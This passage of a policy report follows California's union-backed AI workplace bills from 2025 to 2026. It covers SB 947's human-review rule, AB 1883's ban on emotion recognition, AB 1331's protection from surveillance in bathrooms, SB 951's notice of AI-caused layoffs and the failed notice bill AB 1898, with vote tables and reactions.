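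The Senate Appropriations Committee also reduced the penalty. Until August 29, it was $500 per employee for each violation, so an employer could have owed $100,000 for an illegal camera in a locker room used by 200 employees. The committee removed the words "per employee", after which the penalty for the same camera might have been $500.

The Department of Industrial Relations expected enforcement to cost $1.23 million in the first year and $1.67 million a year after that, roughly two to three times the estimate for SB 7 when that bill still included appeals. The department's figures did not change after the August amendments.

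### The votes in 2025

| Stage | AB 1221 | AB 1331 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly labor committee | 5–0, April 2 | 5–0, April 2 |
| Assembly privacy committee | 10–1, May 1 | 10–3, April 22 |
| Assembly Appropriations Committee | Held, May 23 | 11–3, May 23 |
| Assembly floor | Did not reach it | 55–15, June 5 |
| Senate labor committee | Did not reach it | 4–1, June 25 |
| Senate Judiciary Committee | Did not reach it | 9–2, July 15 |
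| Senate Appropriations Committee | Did not reach it | 5–2, August 29 |
| Senate floor | Did not reach it | No vote |

The Assembly Appropriations Committee decided both bills on the same day, holding AB 1221 on the suspense file and releasing AB 1331 with the amendments on cameras. The record contains no reason for the difference. AB 1331 was also costly, but it was narrower and did not regulate everything an employer did with workers' data. AB 1221 did not advance further and formally died on January 31, 2026, the constitutional deadline for a bill from the previous year to pass its first house. The Assembly closed the bill's file on February 2.

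AB 1331 was ready for a Senate floor vote from September 8, 2025, but on September 13 the Senate moved it to the inactive file at the request of Senator Monique Limón. CalMatters lists no Senate floor vote on the bill that year.

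## What became of the package in 2025 and 2026

None of the federation's three bills had become law by the end of 2025. Newsom had vetoed SB 7, AB 1221 was about to die in committee, and AB 1331 was on the Senate's inactive file. Newsom did sign most of the other bills the federation sponsored that year. The federation pledged to reintroduce SB 7 every year.

In 2026 the federation sponsored five bills that continued or extended the package. Newsom signed four of them on September 30, his last day to act on that year's legislation.

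| 2026 bill | Subject | Link to the 2025 bills | Outcome | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Human review of discipline and dismissal | Successor to SB 7 | Signed | July 1, 2027 |
| AB 1883 | Emotion recognition and neural data | Successor to AB 1221 | Signed | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1331 | Surveillance in bathrooms | Same bill | Signed | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 951 | Notice of layoffs caused by AI | New | Signed | January 1, 2027 |
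| AB 1898 | Notice of AI tools at work | Similar to notice rules in SB 7 and AB 1221 | Held in committee | – |

SB 947 sets its own starting date. The other three laws follow the state's general rule. New laws take effect on January 1 of the following year, according to the law firm Wiley in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

### The 2026 campaign

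On February 4, 2026, Gonzalez and Liz Shuler, the president of the national AFL-CIO, held a press conference near the state capitol. They said Newsom had to address AI's effects on workers if he wanted to be president, according to The Mendocino Voice's *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and many people expect him to run in 2028.

Nine union-backed AI bills eventually reached Newsom. Their sponsors included the federation, the Teamsters, the California Nurses Association, the Communications Workers of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In a September letter to Newsom, Shuler called the nine bills "a floor", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), a republished CalMatters story.

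The California Chamber of Commerce again led the opposition. Its coalition against SB 947 included restaurants, hospitals, farms, cities, counties, Uber and Lyft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) quotes the coalition's complaint that the new bill "undoes many amendments taken in SB 7". This was a fair description of the June version, which again required an independent investigation and banned employers from basing decisions on predictions of workers' behavior. Neither provision was in the bill Newsom signed. The coalition's warning of costly litigation for small employers was less convincing, because workers had already lost the right to sue under the bill.

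It is unclear how much the presidential pressure mattered. Newsom signed a successor to the bill he had vetoed a year earlier, but it was much narrower and left out two provisions he had criticized. After the signing, an AFL-CIO spokesperson said it was too soon to discuss an endorsement (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

### SB 7 and SB 947

SB 947 is mostly what remained of SB 7 after McNerney removed the notices employers would have had to send before using an ADS. He also dropped the restriction on customer ratings, which Newsom had singled out in his veto message. The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the text he signed, which is on the *SB 947* (2026) page of GovBuddy, a bill-tracking site.

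| | SB 7, as vetoed | SB 947, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before using an ADS | 30 days | None |
| Notice to job applicants | Yes | None |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or primary input | No specific limit |
| Decisions needing human review | Discipline, termination, deactivation | Discipline, termination |
| Reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision |
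| If the employer cannot corroborate the output | No specific rule | Employer may not use it |
| Worker's own data | A copy covering 12 months | A description |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

SB 947 kept SB 7's main rules on relying "solely" or "primarily" on an ADS. It also kept the bans on using an ADS to break the law, infer protected status or punish workers for exercising their rights, and the waiver for union contracts.

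If the human reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee. SB 7 had required a review but did not specify what should happen if the reviewer found a mistake.

But the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the output, which is a serious weakness when the data is wrong. If a faulty scanner records that a warehouse employee stopped working for an hour, the scanner's record will seem to confirm the software's low score.

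SB 947 does not define "primarily" either. But if a case shows that an employer used an ADS to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That should make it harder for employers to avoid the law by calling the score one factor among several. The clause is carelessly drafted, though. It refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although legislators had removed deactivation from the rest of the bill, and it mentions termination only later in the sentence. An employer might argue that a dismissal doesn't trigger the rule, but a court could easily reject that reading.

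After making a decision that relied primarily on an ADS, the employer must tell the employee in writing that it used the system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The notice must also name someone to contact. The employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data the system used about them. A description is less useful than the copy of 12 months of data in SB 7, because an employee may need the individual records to find an error.

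SB 947 would not protect the delivery driver in the earlier example, because he is an independent contractor. If the company employed him, it could now base its software mainly on customer ratings. A human reviewer would have to corroborate a recommendation to fire him, but could do so with the same ratings and could also consider online customer reviews. If the software had recorded a road closure as a late delivery, a reviewer who discovered this and found the output misleading would have to set the output aside. But the reviewer would not have to ask the driver what happened, and the driver would have no right to appeal or correct the record.

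SB 947 also does little about pay. The Assembly privacy committee's staff described a company whose AI cameras in delivery vans penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, costing some drivers a bonus. The new law would probably not help those drivers unless the company also disciplined them.

Successive summaries on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) page show that legislators first removed workers' right to sue, and later limited the bill to employees, removed deactivation from the main rules and replaced the copy of the data with a description. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill also lost an appeals process. The final votes were 53–14 in the Assembly, where SB 7 had received 45 votes, and 28–10 in the Senate.

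### AB 1221 and AB 1883

Bryan's new surveillance bill kept very little of AB 1221. The text on GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) page has no rules on notice, data sharing or human review.

AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognize or predict employees' emotional states or to collect their neural data. As late as May, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) floor analysis, the bill also limited facial recognition and banned inferences from a person's gait or about legally protected activity, such as organizing a union. The final text contains none of those bans.

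AB 1883 was written for tools like Cogito, the emotion-recognition program that MetLife required in its call centers. The law might also help Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente. She told Johnson that she had struggled with technology that scored her empathy because her voice is hoarse. But whether an empathy score counts as an inference about her emotional state could depend on how the software works. The law still allows tools that flag people by the way they walk.

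The law also says it does not stop employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety". It is not entirely clear whether this only confirms that ordinary safety cameras are legal or also permits emotion recognition for safety. An employer that monitors drivers for anger or stress could try to rely on the second reading.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce AB 1883, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. An earlier version let employees sue, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that Bryan's amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed that right.

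### AB 1331: from break rooms to bathrooms

AB 1331 was the only one of the three original bills to become law under its own number.

The version Newsom signed covers only bathrooms. The September 2025 version had also protected workers in locker rooms, changing areas, lactation spaces, break rooms and cafeterias. Summaries collected by CalMatters show that one set of amendments replaced the other areas with "a bathroom located in the workplace", removed the off-duty right and changed "workers" to "employees". The signed text also drops the ban on forced implants.

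Employers may not use any surveillance tool to monitor employees in a workplace bathroom without a court order. Employees may leave devices outside, with much the same exceptions as in 2025, including those for badges and personal alarms.

California already prohibited sound and video recording in restrooms, so the law mainly adds protection from other kinds of monitoring, such as location tracking. A warehouse worker with a handheld scanner can now leave it at the door, but the law does not stop her employer from counting the gap in her scans, and it gives her no new protection in the break room.

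### SB 951: disclosing layoffs

The federation turned to job losses, which its 2025 bills had not addressed, with SB 951, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes. In April, the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026) analyzed a version that would have required employers to give workers and the state 90 days' notice before AI or other automation eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Employers with at least 100 workers could not have discharged the affected workers during those 90 days. Employers with more than 100 would have had to give displaced workers the first chance to bid for other jobs. Employers would also have had to report when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, and workers could have sued over violations.

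By July, the notice period was 60 days and the threshold was 50 layoffs within 30 days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) records a proposal to move the layoff notice into Cal/WARN, California's existing law on mass layoffs. That law already required 60 days' notice of one at a workplace with 75 or more employees.

According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) page, the final law adds information to a notice that employers already had to give. If AI or other automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must label the notice as a technology displacement and state how many jobs are affected, what work the technology will take over and what type of system is responsible. The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of the notices and a statewide summary every quarter.

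If a company with 200 call-center employees replaces 60 of them with a chatbot, it must now disclose the reason. It can still lay them off with the same 60 days' notice, and it does not have to retrain them or offer them other work. If it lays off 40 people, or stops replacing those who leave, it may not have to give any notice. The law deals with hiring only through a state report, due by January 1, 2028, which could recommend a notice requirement for employers that stop hiring because of AI.

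Reyes argued that policymakers needed reliable information to prepare for job losses. That is a reasonable case for disclosure, and unions could also use the notices in bargaining. But the information will depend on how employers explain their decisions. The committee's analysis cites 54,836 announced layoffs attributed to AI in 2025 and a survey in which 59 percent of hiring managers admitted emphasizing AI because it "plays better with stakeholders". Companies may be less eager to blame AI in a public notice to the people losing their jobs, so the new figures could instead be too low.

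### AB 1898: the notice bill that failed

SB 947 and AB 1883 lacked the advance notices, but AB 1898, by Assemblymember Nick Schultz, included a close equivalent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1898* (2026) names the federation and Teamsters California as the bill's sponsors. The bill would have required employers to notify workers 90 days before introducing an automated decision system or AI surveillance tool, three times the notice period in SB 7 and AB 1221.

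The bill would also have required workers to sign and return the notice before their employer could use the tool, according to the text on GovBuddy's *AB 1898* (2026) page. Read literally, this could have let one worker delay a new system by refusing to sign. Employers would have had to give workers a yearly list of their AI tools and say whether each new tool would replace any jobs or tasks.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee put AB 1898 on its suspense file on April 29 and held it there on May 14. The bill never reached Newsom before the two-year session ended in August. The new laws therefore give employees no general right to know that their employer is about to introduce an automated system, and under SB 947 they may first hear about one when they are disciplined or fired.

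### Counting the successes

In its September 30 statement, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) quoted Gonzalez celebrating "four first-in-the-nation bills". These were SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331 and AB 1883. The statement's list of "sponsored bills" includes a fifth, AB 1979, which keeps licensed health professionals in charge of clinical decisions, but names the California Nurses Association as its sponsor.

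Johnson counted nine bills in the wider slate from several unions. Newsom signed seven and vetoed two, which would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI and protected health care workers who refused to follow AI recommendations. Before his decisions on those two bills were known, CalMatters reported that he had given labor "only some" of what it wanted. It later changed the headline to "most".

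Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. They omit AB 1898 because it did not reach the governor, and they treat a bill as a success regardless of how much of it survived. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Newsom also vetoed a bill, not among the nine, that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that would affect their members.

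### Reactions to the new laws

Some of the employers' criticism fit earlier versions of the bills better than the final ones. The California Farm Bureau warned in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that AB 1883 would severely restrict productivity monitoring and let employees sue. The final bill restricts productivity monitoring only if the tool uses AI to read emotions or collect neural data, and it leaves enforcement to public officials.

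The Farm Bureau and the Chamber's coalition also objected that SB 947 regulated low-risk software. The bill still defines an ADS broadly and does not exempt small businesses, but the objection is weaker now that employers do not have to send notices before using a system. A café that uses an app to schedule shifts has few duties under SB 947 unless it uses software to discipline or fire someone.

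Supporters called the laws a breakthrough but acknowledged some of their limits. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that California's unions had "put the first big stake in the ground", but that much more remained to be done. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity said the bills ensured that workers could not be "fired by an algorithm, surveilled without limits, or replaced without a safety net". The claim about firing is roughly true for employees, but not for contractors. The other two claims are overstated, because the surveillance laws still allow most monitoring and SB 951 gives displaced workers information rather than income or another job.

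Newsom presented the laws as "putting people at the center" of AI's effects on the workplace, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Gonzalez said of SB 947, "It should be a stronger bill," and maintained that nobody should be fired or disciplined by an algorithm without human oversight.
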